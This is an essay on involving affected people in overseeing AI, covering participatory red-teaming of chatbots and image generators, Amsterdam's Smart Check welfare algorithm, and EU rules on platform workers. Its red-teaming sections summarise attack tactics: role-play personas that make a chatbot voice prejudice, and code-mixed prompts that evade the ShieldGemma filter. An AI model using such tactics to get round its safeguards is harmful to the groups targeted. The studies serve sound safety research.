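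STAR found no reliable difference between group members and non-members in attacking the chatbot, but this doesn't prove they were equally good at it. Based on ranges calculated from the p-values, members could have been anywhere from about 13 percentage points better to 1 point worse at making the chatbot break any rule, and from about 3 points better to 9 points worse at making it break the rule in their instructions.

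STAR told every tester which rule to attack and which group to target, so it removed the step at which experience should help most. In the quiz example, a Roma tester's main advantage is that she might think of asking about team names. STAR therefore doesn't show that anyone can carry out the attacks as long as members of the targeted group judge the results, though that arrangement would spare them from having to provoke the abuse themselves.

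### Letting testers choose what to look for

Nobody appears to have repeated STAR's comparison of attackers. In the closest later study, *Going PLACES* (2026), Rastogi, Bhutani and colleagues let students at universities in Ghana, Nigeria and two Indian states decide for themselves what to test. The students submitted 26,139 harmful images from AI image generators, with the prompts that produced them. The researchers compared these with 3,025 submissions to Adversarial Nibbler, an online challenge with the same submission form. Anyone could join that challenge, but *Adversarial Nibbler* (2024) reports that nobody in Africa wrote a prompt during the first round, although some people there visited the challenge's information page.

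The students found failures that did not fit the form's categories. One asked for a surgeon from the Ewe people of West Africa and got an image of a White man operating on a sheep. The mistake is obvious to anyone who sees the image, but a tester who had never heard of the Ewe would not have requested it. Other images were harmful only by local standards, such as a man waving with his left hand, which people in Ghana consider rude, or a monitor lizard inside a house, which one student in Karnataka considered a bad omen. Rastogi and colleagues leave open how developers should respond to such images.

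Many students also mixed English with local languages, which exposed a weakness in a safety filter called ShieldGemma. The researchers translated the non-English words and ran both versions of each prompt through the filter. It flagged 5.5% of the English versions, but missed 39% of those prompts in their original mixed form. It also flagged some mixed prompts whose English versions it had passed, bringing the share of mixed prompts flagged to 4.9%. Some of the 39% may therefore reflect general inconsistency rather than a problem with mixed languages.

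*Going PLACES* shows that local testers found different faults, but not how much of the difference came from their backgrounds. The students had workshops, supervisors and regular feedback that urged them to draw on their own lives. They also outnumbered the online challenge's participants by about five to one, and a single person had supplied much of that challenge's most distinctive material. The students covered a wider range of subjects, but 58% of their prompts referred to something specific to a culture, compared with about 74% in the online challenge. To separate the effect of background from that of training, researchers would have to give local and outside testers the same workshops and number of hours.

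### What it costs the testers

Testers who look for prejudice against their own group have to read it, and often have to ask the AI to express it. Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, studied the effects in South Korea, where many people look down on graduates of universities outside Seoul. Twenty students and graduates of such universities each spent 45 minutes trying to make a commercial chatbot, usually ChatGPT, express this prejudice.

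The participants made 82 attempts, of which they judged 52 successful, 16 unsuccessful and 14 unclear. They often gave the chatbot a prejudiced character to play and used situations from their own lives, such as a job interview or a blind date. One private tutor based a scenario on what older students had told him about parents who wanted tutors from prestigious universities. Most participants struggled at first but improved quickly after their first success.

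The 63% success rate is weak evidence of how good these testers were. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) compared eight ways of evaluating the same outputs and found that the choice of evaluator and cut-off could change the success rate and, in one comparison, which model seemed safer. More importantly, the Korean study had no comparison group of outsiders, such as graduates of Seoul's top universities, who might have found fewer harmful answers or just as many. The study is good evidence of the strategies people use and the burden the work places on them, but it cannot show that they detect more harms than outsiders would.

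Kim and colleagues measured the participants' state of mind before and after the task. The effect size below is the average change divided by how much the change varied between people, and researchers usually call 0.8 or more large:

| Measure | Change | Effect size |
|---|---|---|
| Distress | Rose | 1.08 |
| Negative feelings | Rose | 1.00 |
| Awareness of stigma | Rose | 0.71 |
| Esteem for their group | Fell | 0.47 |
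| Individual self-esteem | No significant change | – |

Five of the 20 participants reacted in ways that worried the researchers, including a pounding heart, shame, and a feeling that their future might not turn out well. Some thought the chatbot's answers showed what society secretly thinks, because it had learned from so many people's writing. One man whose attacks all failed felt ashamed of having used his own experiences to try to make a machine call him inferior. Most participants still valued the experience and were willing to do it again, and 14 thought 45 minutes was too short.

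Red teaming could do participants more harm in other settings, because these researchers excluded seven volunteers who showed possible symptoms of trauma and watched the others for signs of distress. They did not follow up with participants, so it is unknown how long the effects lasted. They also had no comparison group, so they couldn't tell whether spending 45 minutes on prejudice against one's own group is worse than spending it on prejudice against another group.

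Playing the attacker may itself be harmful. In *When Testing AI Tests Us*, Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025) contrast red teamers with content moderators, who mostly review what other people have made. They cite a virtual reality version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, in which participants gave electric shocks to a character they knew was not real. The participants still showed physical signs of stress, even when the character communicated only by text.

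### What happens to the findings

Testers may accept these burdens because they expect someone to fix what they find. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who worked in red teaming or closely with it, and many described organisations that did not want to hear about serious faults. Red teaming usually began after developers had built the system, and sometimes just before release, when repairs were expensive and could delay the launch. One tester's boss hinted on the fifth day that the "blue team", which defends the system, should win.

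Another tester's team paused the sensors of a weather prediction system and generated false disaster reports. The company's leaders first thought the false reports might make good social media promotion. Later they ordered the team to stop its attacks, although the defenders could not repair the flaw. An engineer at an online retailer told Ren and colleagues that her company aimed to be the second-least compliant in its industry on AI safety, because regulators would go after the least compliant.

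The people doing this work often had little standing. On one government project, six junior red teamers faced 17 senior engineers, and another red team consisted of four part-time interns. One engineer described how managers gradually moved the review of AI-generated pornography from men to women, whom they considered less likely to quit. Seventeen interviews in one country can't show how common any of this is, and the account of the pornography reviews comes mainly from one person.

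The interviews cover low-status work more than unpaid work, but Ren and colleagues cite earlier research in which members of marginalised groups volunteered for AI ethics tasks, with little benefit to their careers. Gillespie and colleagues write that AI companies sometimes reward outside experts with software credits, job opportunities or bragging rights instead of money. If a company recruits people at risk on similar terms, they will probably have even lower status than the interns.

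### Fair terms for testers

If the company in the quiz example decides to recruit Roma testers, an open call on its website might attract very few, as happened with the image challenge in Africa, so it should work with Roma organisations in several places. It needs more than one or two testers, since no one person can speak for all Roma. It should also let Roma employees decline without giving a reason. STAR's results suggest assigning these testers to open-ended searches and to judging hate speech, where their knowledge is most likely to matter, and letting anyone carry out attacks that follow detailed instructions.

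Pay should cover every hour, including training, breaks and debriefing, at the rate the company pays other specialists. Weidinger and colleagues paid by time, at or above the local living wage, so that nobody had a reason to rush. Kim and colleagues paid $38 for a session of two to two and a half hours, and promised the full amount to anyone who stopped early. In Ghana and Nigeria, the universities working with Rastogi and colleagues paid students per prompt, which gives a distressed student a financial reason to keep going.

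To give meaningful consent, testers need to know what they will read, how it has affected others, and what will happen to their findings. One Korean participant hoped that her hurt would help to make AI more ethical. But the researchers did not control ChatGPT or the other products, so they could not promise that anyone would fix them. The chatbot company can make that promise, and if it doesn't intend to fix them, it should say so before anyone signs up. Testers should also be able to withdraw their consent partway through a session.

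Support should be part of the budget from the start. When Rastogi and colleagues paid for a counsellor at the university in Punjab, about 39% of the students used the service. Pendse and colleagues recommend debriefing with other testers, varied assignments, and a professional body that could bargain for better conditions across companies. They borrowed these ideas from actors, therapists, conflict photographers and content moderators, and did not test them on red teams. Kim and colleagues suggest counting good answers as achievements too, so that a tester doesn't succeed only when the chatbot insults her. Their own project used short sessions, meditation and debriefing, but they can't tell which of these helped.

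Finally, testing should begin while developers can still change the design, and the company should have a duty to respond to each confirmed finding. A named manager should reply in writing by a fixed date, saying what the company will change or why it won't change anything. The person who found the fault could then check any repair.

A developer with a duty to respond to objections doesn't have to agree with them. One student in *Going PLACES* objected to an image of a Christian choir singing carols outside a mosque. A developer might reasonably decide not to block such pictures, because other people could see them as a sign of friendship between religions, but it would still have to give the student its reason.

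### Inclusion without power

Gillespie and colleagues note that some critics already regard red teaming as "security theater", a performance that reassures the public while companies release harmful products. Adding people at risk could make the performance more convincing without making the product safer. A simple calculation shows how much depends on the company's response. The share of harms that a red team gets repaired is

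$$\text{repaired} = \text{tested for} \times \text{recognised} \times \text{fixed once reported}$$

With invented figures:

| Red team | Tested for | Recognised | Fixed once reported | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders, responsive company | 20% | 50% | 50% | 5% |
| People at risk, responsive company | 30% | 80% | 50% | 12% |
| People at risk, unresponsive company | 30% | 80% | 10% | 2.4% |

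In this example, the people at risk find more than twice as many harms as the outsiders. But even with people at risk on its red team, the unresponsive company repairs fewer than half as many harms as the responsive company does with outsiders, and it could still advertise the better red team. The critics are therefore right that inclusion can be for show, and a buyer or regulator should ask what a company repaired as well as who tested the product.

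If the only goal is to find and fix harms, testers don't need control over the product, as long as someone with control acts on their reports. Fairness requires more than this, but a red team usually starts work after the company has made the most important decisions.

Pranav, Valentine and colleagues (2026), in *Queering the Audits*, encountered this limit with 16 queer participants at an AI conference. The participants examined four imagined systems, including a therapy chatbot for queer teenagers and a filter that removes sexually explicit images. They traced many harms to how developers chose the problem and collected the data, and asked who had defined "sexually explicit". They also objected to contract terms that let companies profit from users' most private disclosures. Prompting a finished chatbot would not repair these faults. The study had no comparison group, and Pranav and colleagues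 acknowledge that they cannot show their participants found harms a technical audit would miss.

Giving testers a veto would be the most direct remedy, but different groups can want opposite things from the same product, and 16 conference participants have no mandate from everyone they resemble. Public bodies also face the question of whether affected people should help decide if a system goes into use at all, as Amsterdam did with its welfare recipients. A private company could take the more modest step of letting testers publish any finding it hasn't answered by the deadline, without details that would enable misuse. Confidentiality agreements often forbid this at present. Testers still could not dictate a repair, but the company could no longer hide the fault while taking credit for inviting them.

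## Welfare recipients and Amsterdam's fraud detection model

From April 2013 to November 2019, Dutch officials used a risk classification model to decide which applications for childcare and rent benefits to check by hand. Each month the model gave every new or changed application a score from 0 to 1, and staff reviewed as many of the highest-scoring ones as they had time for. Until October 2018, not having Dutch nationality raised a childcare applicant's score, which the country's data protection authority later ruled unlawful and discriminatory. The finance ministry told parliament in *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2021) that the reviewers knew neither an applicant's score nor why the model had selected her. Unlike the supermarket chain's reviewers, they didn't learn these things even after judging the file, so they couldn't notice that nationality had counted against a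 family. Their decisions were also used to train the model.

The reviewers checked each file against a law that itself caused harm. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), a missing signature on a childcare contract was enough for the authorities to reclaim everything a family had received, often tens of thousands of euros. *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024), a government study of the manual checks, reports that officials cut or stopped benefits in 60% to 70% of the applications the model selected. In a sample of 600 such childcare applications, 221 applicants had not fully answered a request for documents. Officials sent only 71 of them a reminder, although the law required one before they could stop the benefit.

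Families whom officials selected in other ways fared no better than those the model selected. The study found no sign that reviewers treated the model's selections more harshly, and only about 5,500 of the more than 80,000 people in that group are recognised victims of the wider affair. The model helped determine whom officials examined, and strict rules turned small mistakes into ruinous debts, so a reviewer could bankrupt a family by following instructions. Tens of thousands of parents and children suffered, and the Dutch government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

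### What Smart Check was for

In 2019, Amsterdam began designing Smart Check, a model for screening social assistance applications, to show that a city could do this fairly. Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw obtained several versions of the model and data on its results. They described the project in *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), which the Pulitzer Center also published. The statistics are in Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*.

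When someone in Amsterdam applies for social assistance, a caseworker decides whether the application looks suspicious enough to send to an investigator. Investigators can demand bank statements, summon the applicant and visit her home unannounced. The city's Smart Check model was meant to make the caseworker's decision instead. It predicted whether an application was "investigation-worthy", meaning it probably contained a significant error, which could be an honest mistake. The model used 15 facts about the applicant, such as her assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses, and flagged anyone who scored above 0.56. It did not use gender, nationality or age, and its designers chose a type of algorithm that lets people see how each fact affects the score.

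The city had good reasons to try the model. Caseworkers were already screening every application, and more than half of the resulting investigations found nothing wrong, according to Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser to the city and former fraud investigator. Choosing more accurately which applications to investigate would spare innocent people an intrusive investigation. It could also catch mistakes before they grew into debts, which national law obliges cities to recover. The city projected that the model would keep up to 125 people out of debt collection and save €2.4 million a year. People would still make every decision. According to *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the national Algorithm Register, one employee would check whether a flagged application needed investigating, a second would investigate it, and a third would decide on the benefit. Staff would also have training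 and written instructions to counter automation bias.

### How the city measured and corrected bias

The developers trained Smart Check on about 3,400 past investigations. Sennay Ghebreab, who directs a University of Amsterdam laboratory that the city consulted, warned that if caseworkers had wrongly suspected one ethnic group more often, the model could learn to do the same.

To look for bias, the city ran the model on applications from the previous year and had experts re-examine the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The results for the original model show how much depends on the choice of measure:

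| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of applicants with nothing wrong | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first three measures suggest bias against non-Dutch applicants, and the fourth suggests bias against Dutch applicants. The city chose the second measure because it wanted the burden of needless investigations to fall equally on each group.

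That choice has a cost for honest applicants. If *w* is the share of a group's applications that deserve investigation, and *r* is the chance that the model flags someone with nothing wrong, the city's measure is

$$s = (1-w)\,r$$

The figures in the table imply that *w* was about 47% for Dutch applicants and 60% for non-Dutch ones. If the city had brought *s* down to 13.7% for both groups, the model would still have flagged 34% of non-Dutch applicants with nothing wrong, compared with 26% of Dutch ones. No adjustment can make all four measures equal while *w* differs. The values of *w* come from investigators' judgments, which the city admitted were open to interpretation, so part of the difference between the groups could reflect bias.

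By the city's measure, the original model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch nationality, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. It also wrongly flagged men more often than women. The city then tested its caseworkers in the same way, which organisations rarely do, and found that they wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often.

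The developers corrected the nationality bias by changing how much each past case counted in training. Among applications that had deserved investigation, they gave more weight to those from people with Western nationalities and less to those from people with non-Western nationalities. Among applications with nothing wrong, they did the reverse. This almost removed the gap between Western and non-Western applicants, and in internal tests the model appeared to be 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But they did not try to correct the bias against men, and Lighthouse Reports found that the reweighting widened the gap between full-time parents and everyone else.

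### What happened in the pilot

In the spring and summer of 2023 the city ran the model on nearly 1,600 new applications, this time with real consequences. The model was biased again, but in the opposite direction. It was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and it wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. According to Lighthouse Reports, it also led to more investigations than the caseworkers' screening had, and was hardly any better at finding applications that warranted investigation.

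The city's account is more favourable. According to its research platform, openresearch.amsterdam, the final evaluation found that the model appeared to perform better than the old method and produced fewer wrongful flags, while the analysis of bias was inconclusive. The accounts are hard to reconcile, partly because the model replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so the city couldn't compare the two methods on the same applications.

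It could still be fair to call the gap between men and women "inconclusive". Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men and 12.2% of the women. The gap would be 2.2 percentage points with a standard error of about 1.6, so it could easily be due to chance. If the rates were 30% and 36.6%, the gap would be nearly three times its standard error and unlikely to be due to chance.

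Some of the trouble arose because more than half of the training cases had deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. A model trained on so many bad applications will tend to flag too many new ones, which the city could have corrected by raising the threshold above 0.56. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain. It means that the reassuring test on old applications poorly predicted how the model would treat new applicants.

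In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible for social affairs, stopped the project. The city had required that the model not discriminate, and nobody could say with certainty that it met this condition. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, would have preferred to test and refine the model for about another 12 months. The city estimated it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte.

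### Whom the city asked, and when

Many people had given their opinion by then, though at different stages and with different amounts of power:

| Who | When | Position | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data scientists and fraud investigators | From 2019 | Built the model | Chose its design |
| Data protection officer, Personal Data Commission, Deloitte | During development | Approved | Reviewed the plans |
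| Participation Council | Late 2021 to March 2022 | Stop the project | Advice |
| Hans de Zwart, digital rights researcher | February to November 2023 | Stop the project | Advice |
| City councillors | From March 2023 | Some wanted a debate on principles | No vote before the pilot |
| Alderman | November 2023 | Stopped the project | Final say, which the councillors endorsed in April 2024 |

Caseworkers took part mostly through their work. Their past decisions determined which cases the model learned from, and enforcement staff checked the applications it flagged. People like Bodaar, who had been a social worker before he investigated fraud, also brought some front-line experience to the project.

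The Participation Council was a committee of up to 15 benefit recipients and representatives of interest groups. City staff presented the plan to it in late 2021, after about two years of work on the model. After two more meetings, the council wrote in March 2022 that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and that the city should end it. It objected that using age as a risk factor was discriminatory, and that the city was using people's data without enough transparency or democratic control. It also considered the model disproportionate, because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The developers removed age and some other variables but kept working on the model, and the council took no further part.

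Elisabeth IJmker, a Green councillor, learned of the project in the month the pilot was due to begin. She felt the city was informing elected councillors rather than asking them to decide. De Zwart had advised the city informally on its AI systems for nearly two years, but he learned of Smart Check only in February 2023. That November, he presented his formal recommendation to stop it.

### What the tests found and what only people could object to

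The recipients and the statisticians found different faults. The Participation Council identified age as a problem two months before the city had results from its bias test. But the test, not the council, showed that the model was most biased against men and people with non-Western nationalities, and only the pilot revealed the reversal. Recipients who see only their own letters from the welfare office can't calculate how often the model wrongly flags each group, just as the supermarket chain's reviewers couldn't find a gap in shortlisting rates by reading single files.

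De Zwart's main technical objection was that correcting the bias between two large groups does not guarantee fairness to the smaller groups within them, such as migrant women, or migrant women in a particular neighbourhood. A test could check this in principle, but the groups soon become too small for a reliable result. If 5% of the applicants in the pilot belonged to such a group, that would be 80 people. If the model wrongly flagged 10% of them, the city would have to judge its fairness to that group from eight cases.

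Other objections would have remained even if every test had come out well. One was that the model's benefits might not justify scoring everyone. By the Participation Council's figure, the city would process the data of 970 honest applicants to find 30 dishonest ones. The city could reply that caseworkers already read all 1,000 applications, and that it was looking for honest mistakes as well as fraud. That is a reasonable answer to a complaint about efficiency, but it doesn't address De Zwart's objection that a government should not judge someone by how people with similar records behaved in the past. Amnesty International (2026) has since assessed risk profiling systems in countries including Denmark, France and the Netherlands, and concluded that in many cases they have led to human rights violations. Algorithm Audit, a Dutch organisation that checks public-sector systems, would allow such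 profiling under strict conditions.

Others shared the recipients' view that the model should not exist, but the Participation Council had said so almost a year before de Zwart saw the plan. Recipients also described the problem differently. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member who helped to found an organisation for women on welfare in the 1970s, wanted to know whether the model would benefit her. She and other advocates thought that the city should be dealing with benefits that lagged behind the cost of living, the duty to document every change in their circumstances, and officials' distrust of recipients. Henk Kroon of the Amsterdam Welfare Association feared that officials would hide behind "digital walls", which would make mistakes harder to correct. A table of wrongful flags covers none of these concerns, and a city that defines its problem as choosing the right people to investigate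 will have no reason to measure them.

De Koning doubted that the Participation Council would ever have supported the model, because there was "too much emotion" in the group about the benefits system. That may be true, but officials who have never needed benefits are probably poor judges of how much distrust is reasonable. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* (2025) summarises surveys of more than 3,200 people in the United States and the United Kingdom. Participants chose between waiting, for example, eight weeks for a human decision on benefits and getting a faster AI decision with a 5% to 30% higher risk of wrongful rejection. Recipients were more reluctant than non-recipients to accept the AI. Non-recipients overestimated recipients' trust in it, even when the researchers paid them for accurate guesses. Telling people that they could appeal to a human made little difference.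 The surveys support asking recipients directly but don't show that recipients are better at finding faults.

### Whether the consultation changed the outcome

Two critiques of participation offer ways to judge what Amsterdam did. In *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020) warn against "participation-washing", or using public involvement to make a project look fair. They distinguish three kinds of participation: work, such as labelling data or simply producing it; consultation, which is short and can be just for show if the experts ignore what they hear; and justice, a long-term partnership on equal terms. In *Power to the People?*, Birhane, Isaac and colleagues (2022) stress power, quoting Sherry Arnstein's 1969 argument that participation without a redistribution of power is "an empty and frustrating process" for people who have none,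 and lets those in charge claim that they considered every side.

Much of this applies to Amsterdam. Past applicants contributed to the model through records of their own investigations, which Sloane and colleagues would call participation as work. The Participation Council met three times about a design that already existed. It could influence which variables the model used, but when it rejected the whole project, the city went ahead anyway. According to openresearch.amsterdam, however, citizen participation played a "crucial role" in the development phase.

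The charge of participation-washing goes too far. The city changed the model in response to the recipients' criticism, tested its own caseworkers, gave journalists the means to check its work, and dropped the project when the results were bad. An organisation that only wanted to look fair would have had little reason to do most of this.

The city seems to have stopped the project because of the pilot results rather than the recipients' advice. That advice, given in March 2022, did not prevent the pilot a year later, and the alderman stopped the project only after the pilot failed to rule out discrimination. The development team had also expected the city to cancel the project if they could not correct the bias. The city would probably have continued if the pilot had shown equal treatment and fewer needless investigations, even though the recipients would have objected just as strongly to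 the model's existence.

The consultation may still have had an indirect effect. Groot Wassink told councillors that continuing with a biased algorithm would have been very hard to justify, and that other parties would rightly have criticised the decision. That pressure came partly from the childcare benefits affair, but people who had opposed the model from the start could also say they had warned the city. De Zwart's recommendation reached the city only weeks before the decision. Birhane and colleagues note that the effects of participation are often gradual and hard to measure, and one city's decision isn't enough to determine how much each influence contributed. A clearer test would be a case where a model passes its pilot but recipients still oppose it.

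Amsterdam dropped the model because of bias, so it never had to answer the recipients' broader objection. It went back to screening by caseworkers, which its own test had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, found this hard to accept, since many of de Zwart's criticisms apply to caseworkers too. The city promised a report on caseworkers' biases but postponed it several times. Van der Vliet was not surprised that the old process discriminated, and said that recipients had always thought so. A city that holds an algorithm to a standard its staff don't meet should at least keep measuring the staff's bias.

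Giving recipients a veto would have ended the project in 2022, before the pilot exposed anyone to wrongful investigation. But a committee of 15 can't claim to speak for the roughly 35,000 people in Amsterdam who receive social assistance, or for the residents who pay for it. Birhane and colleagues argue that participation should not replace democratic institutions where the state uses coercive powers, and investigating people's homes and bank accounts is one such power. On this view, the more serious failure was that elected councillors had no vote before the pilot. They could have voted in spring 2022, with the recipients' advice available and a duty to answer it publicly. The EU AI Act's impact assessment would not guarantee this, because it leaves consultation optional.

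The Participation Council no longer existed when the councillors endorsed the alderman's decision in April 2024. In February 2024, the municipality had repealed the rules that established it, stating that an evaluation had found the system was not working properly (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2024). There is no evidence that the council's opposition to Smart Check was the reason. Its successor is an advisory council with at most twelve seats. Under a 2025 amendment to the council's rules, at least six must go to recipients or representatives of their organisations (*Wijzigingsbesluit verordening op de Adviesraad Participatiewet*, 2025).

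## Platform workers and the review of automated decisions

Amsterdam's welfare recipients could advise the city but couldn't make it follow or answer their advice. People who work through apps such as Uber and Deliveroo are gaining stronger rights. About 43 million people in the EU do this kind of work, according to *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026). Software assigns their jobs, sets their pay and can cut off their accounts. EU data protection law already restricts decisions that software makes alone. A 2024 directive adds a role for workers' representatives and forbids companies from punishing overseers for doing their job.

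### When a decision counts as automated

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Losing an account and the income that comes with it meets that description. A company may still automate such a decision if a contract with the person makes this necessary, if a law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray, a company that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

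Article 22 covers only decisions made solely by automated means, so it doesn't apply if a person genuinely takes part. Like the AI Act's exemptions, this tempts companies to add a nominal reviewer. In 2025 the Dutch Data Protection Authority drafted guidance on how much the reviewer must do. According to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026), the draft requires the reviewer to have real authority to overrule the software and to use it when warranted. As with the Spanish police and VioGén, how often a reviewer agrees with the software isn't enough to show whether they meet this standard.

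### How Uber deactivated drivers

On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled in three linked cases that drivers had brought against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola Cabs. One concerned four drivers whose accounts Uber had closed for alleged fraud. According to *Uber judgment*, a summary by the law firm BDK Advokati, software called ERAF applied dozens of rules to detect signs of fraud, and two members of Uber's operational risk team then made the final decision. Internal protocols required them to examine other facts before confirming fraud. Uber told all four drivers that its decision was final, but told only one of them what the alleged fraud was.

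Uber's formal oversight was strong, since two people had to act before it closed an account, as with the football club's face recognition matches. But Uber couldn't show the court how they had influenced the result. WageIndicator's *April 2023* reports that the court had no examples or figures for cases in which the Kraków team had spoken to a temporarily blocked driver before deciding. Nothing showed that the reviews were "much more than a purely symbolic act". For three of the drivers, the court therefore treated the decisions as solely automated and found that Uber had breached Article 22.

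The fourth driver lost on this point because Uber had held a personal interview before the deactivation, which made real human involvement plausible. The court ruled on how Uber had made its decisions, not on whether any of the drivers had committed fraud. It also overturned the lower court's finding on human review, as the barristers' chambers Fountain Court (2023) notes, so the two courts disagreed about whether the same reviewers counted as real human involvement.

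An interview is worth looking for because it can give a reviewer information that the software never had. Suppose the software flags a driver for taking long detours, which can be a way to inflate fares. Her GPS record looks the same whether she was cheating or avoiding a closed bridge. Two reviewers who see only that record will make the same mistake as the software, however careful they are. If one of them calls her, she can mention the bridge. She might be lying, so the reviewer would still need to check whether it was closed.

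### What the Platform Work Directive adds

The European Union's Platform Work Directive (*Directive (EU) 2024/2831 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2024) regulates automated systems that monitor people who work through platforms or that make or support significant decisions about them. It covers systems that follow simple rules as well as AI. Under Article 10(5), a human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account. The directive doesn't define how much thought the person must give the decision, so courts may have to ask the same questions as the Amsterdam court. The rule could become more important if the EU weakens Article 22 of the GDPR. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a new version of that article, which according to PPC Land would let a company decide by automated means alone even where a human could have made the decision.

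Platforms must also oversee the effects of individual decisions and evaluate them at least every two years, and they must involve workers' representatives in the evaluation. The evaluation covers working conditions and equal treatment. If it finds a high risk of discrimination, or decisions that infringed someone's rights, the platform must take steps to prevent a recurrence, such as changing or abandoning the system.

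In 2020 a court in Bologna ruled that Deliveroo's system unlawfully reduced riders' access to shifts after they missed work, even if they had been ill or on strike. The system did not take account of the reasons for absences, which the riders knew. Representatives could raise such a problem during an evaluation, before anyone has to sue.

Platforms must also consult workers' representatives before introducing an automated system or substantially changing its use. The representatives may bring an expert of their choice where they need one, and a platform with more than 250 workers in the country must pay the expert's proportionate costs. As in Amsterdam, however, the right to be consulted does not include the right to veto.

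Individual workers can demand an explanation of any decision that an automated system took or supported, and discuss it with a contact person who has the necessary competence, training and authority. If the platform suspends an account or refuses payment, it must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. The worker can then request a review, and the platform must reply within two weeks. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it within two weeks "of the adoption of the decision", or pay compensation if it can't. If those two weeks run from the original decision, a worker who waits ten days to request a review could receive the reply after the deadline for correcting the decision has passed.

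Workers can use this right only if they know about it. PPC Land reports that nearly two in five residents surveyed by the Dutch regulator did not know they could ask for human intervention in an automated decision. The rule that a human must decide on suspensions applies whether or not anyone asks.

The directive gives self-employed platform workers fewer rights than employees. Most of its rules on automated systems protect both groups, but the "workers' representatives" who take part in evaluations and consultations represent only people with an employment relationship. Representatives of the self-employed may receive the results of an evaluation but have no right to help carry it out. The directive partly makes up for this by presuming that people are employees where the facts show that the platform directs and controls their work, unless the platform proves otherwise. Some self-employed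 people are also excluded from the right to an explanation and review because they count as "business users" under another EU law.

A platform that uses AI to allocate work or end contracts may have to comply with both this directive and the AI Act, whose Articles 14 and 26 set the general duties on oversight:

| | AI Act | Platform Work Directive |
|---|---|---|
| Who oversees | People whom the deployer appoints, with the necessary competence, training, authority and support | People whom the platform appoints, in sufficient numbers, with the necessary competence, training and authority, including to override |
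| Who must be involved | Employers inform workers and their representatives but need not consult them | Workers' representatives take part in evaluations, and platforms consult them about major changes |
| Who is protected from retaliation | Whistleblowers who report breaches of the Act, but not overseers as such | Overseers doing their job, and workers or representatives who complain or enforce their rights |

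### Four countries by the deadline

A directive binds governments, and a courier generally can't enforce it against a private company until her country has written it into national law. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to do this, and only four met the deadline, according to *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery* (Stawiska, 2026). *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (Haász, 2026) names them as Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia. About ten others had finished consultations or published plans, and Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had already met parts of the directive.

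Simet and Bacciarelli counted eight countries that hadn't published a draft law, including Germany and Denmark. Bronowicka and Kocher reported in November, in *Employees without Employers* (2026), that the Bundesrat, which represents Germany's state governments, had recently called on the federal government to present a draft. On the day of the deadline, the Commission urged countries to act "swiftly, fully and effectively", according to *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (The Brussels Times, 2026). The Commission can also take countries to the EU's Court of Justice, which in 2025 fined Germany €34 million for its delay in implementing the whistleblower directive.

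### Why overseers need protection

An overseer who notices a wrongful suspension still has to object to it. If her manager counts overrides against her, she may need to be much surer before she does. Let *q* be the probability, in her view, that the suspension is wrong. Correcting a wrongful suspension is worth *b* to her, every objection costs her *k*, and an objection that turns out to be mistaken costs her a further *m*. She will object if

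$$q > \frac{k+m}{b+m}$$

If *b* is 10, *m* is 5 and objecting costs her nothing, she will object whenever she sees more than a one-in-three chance of a mistake. If each objection costs her 4, perhaps through a smaller bonus, she will keep quiet until the chance exceeds 60%. She can still judge decisions as well as before, but her detection rate falls because she reports fewer of her doubts. A company that tested her with planted errors might wrongly conclude that she needed more training.

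Adding a second overseer is a poor remedy for fear of objecting, because the same manager can frighten both. Suppose half of all wrongful suspensions are obvious and half are doubtful. If two overseers each notice 80% of both kinds, and their misses are independent, together they will notice 96% of wrongful suspensions. But if neither dares to object in doubtful cases, they will stop only 48%. Hiring overseers from different backgrounds wouldn't change this if they all feared the same manager.

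Article 10(2) protects overseers from dismissal or its equivalent, disciplinary measures and other adverse treatment for exercising their functions, which include overriding automated decisions. The AI Act has no such rule. Whistleblower protection is a weak substitute, because an overseer who overrides a doubtful suspension usually isn't reporting that her employer broke the law.

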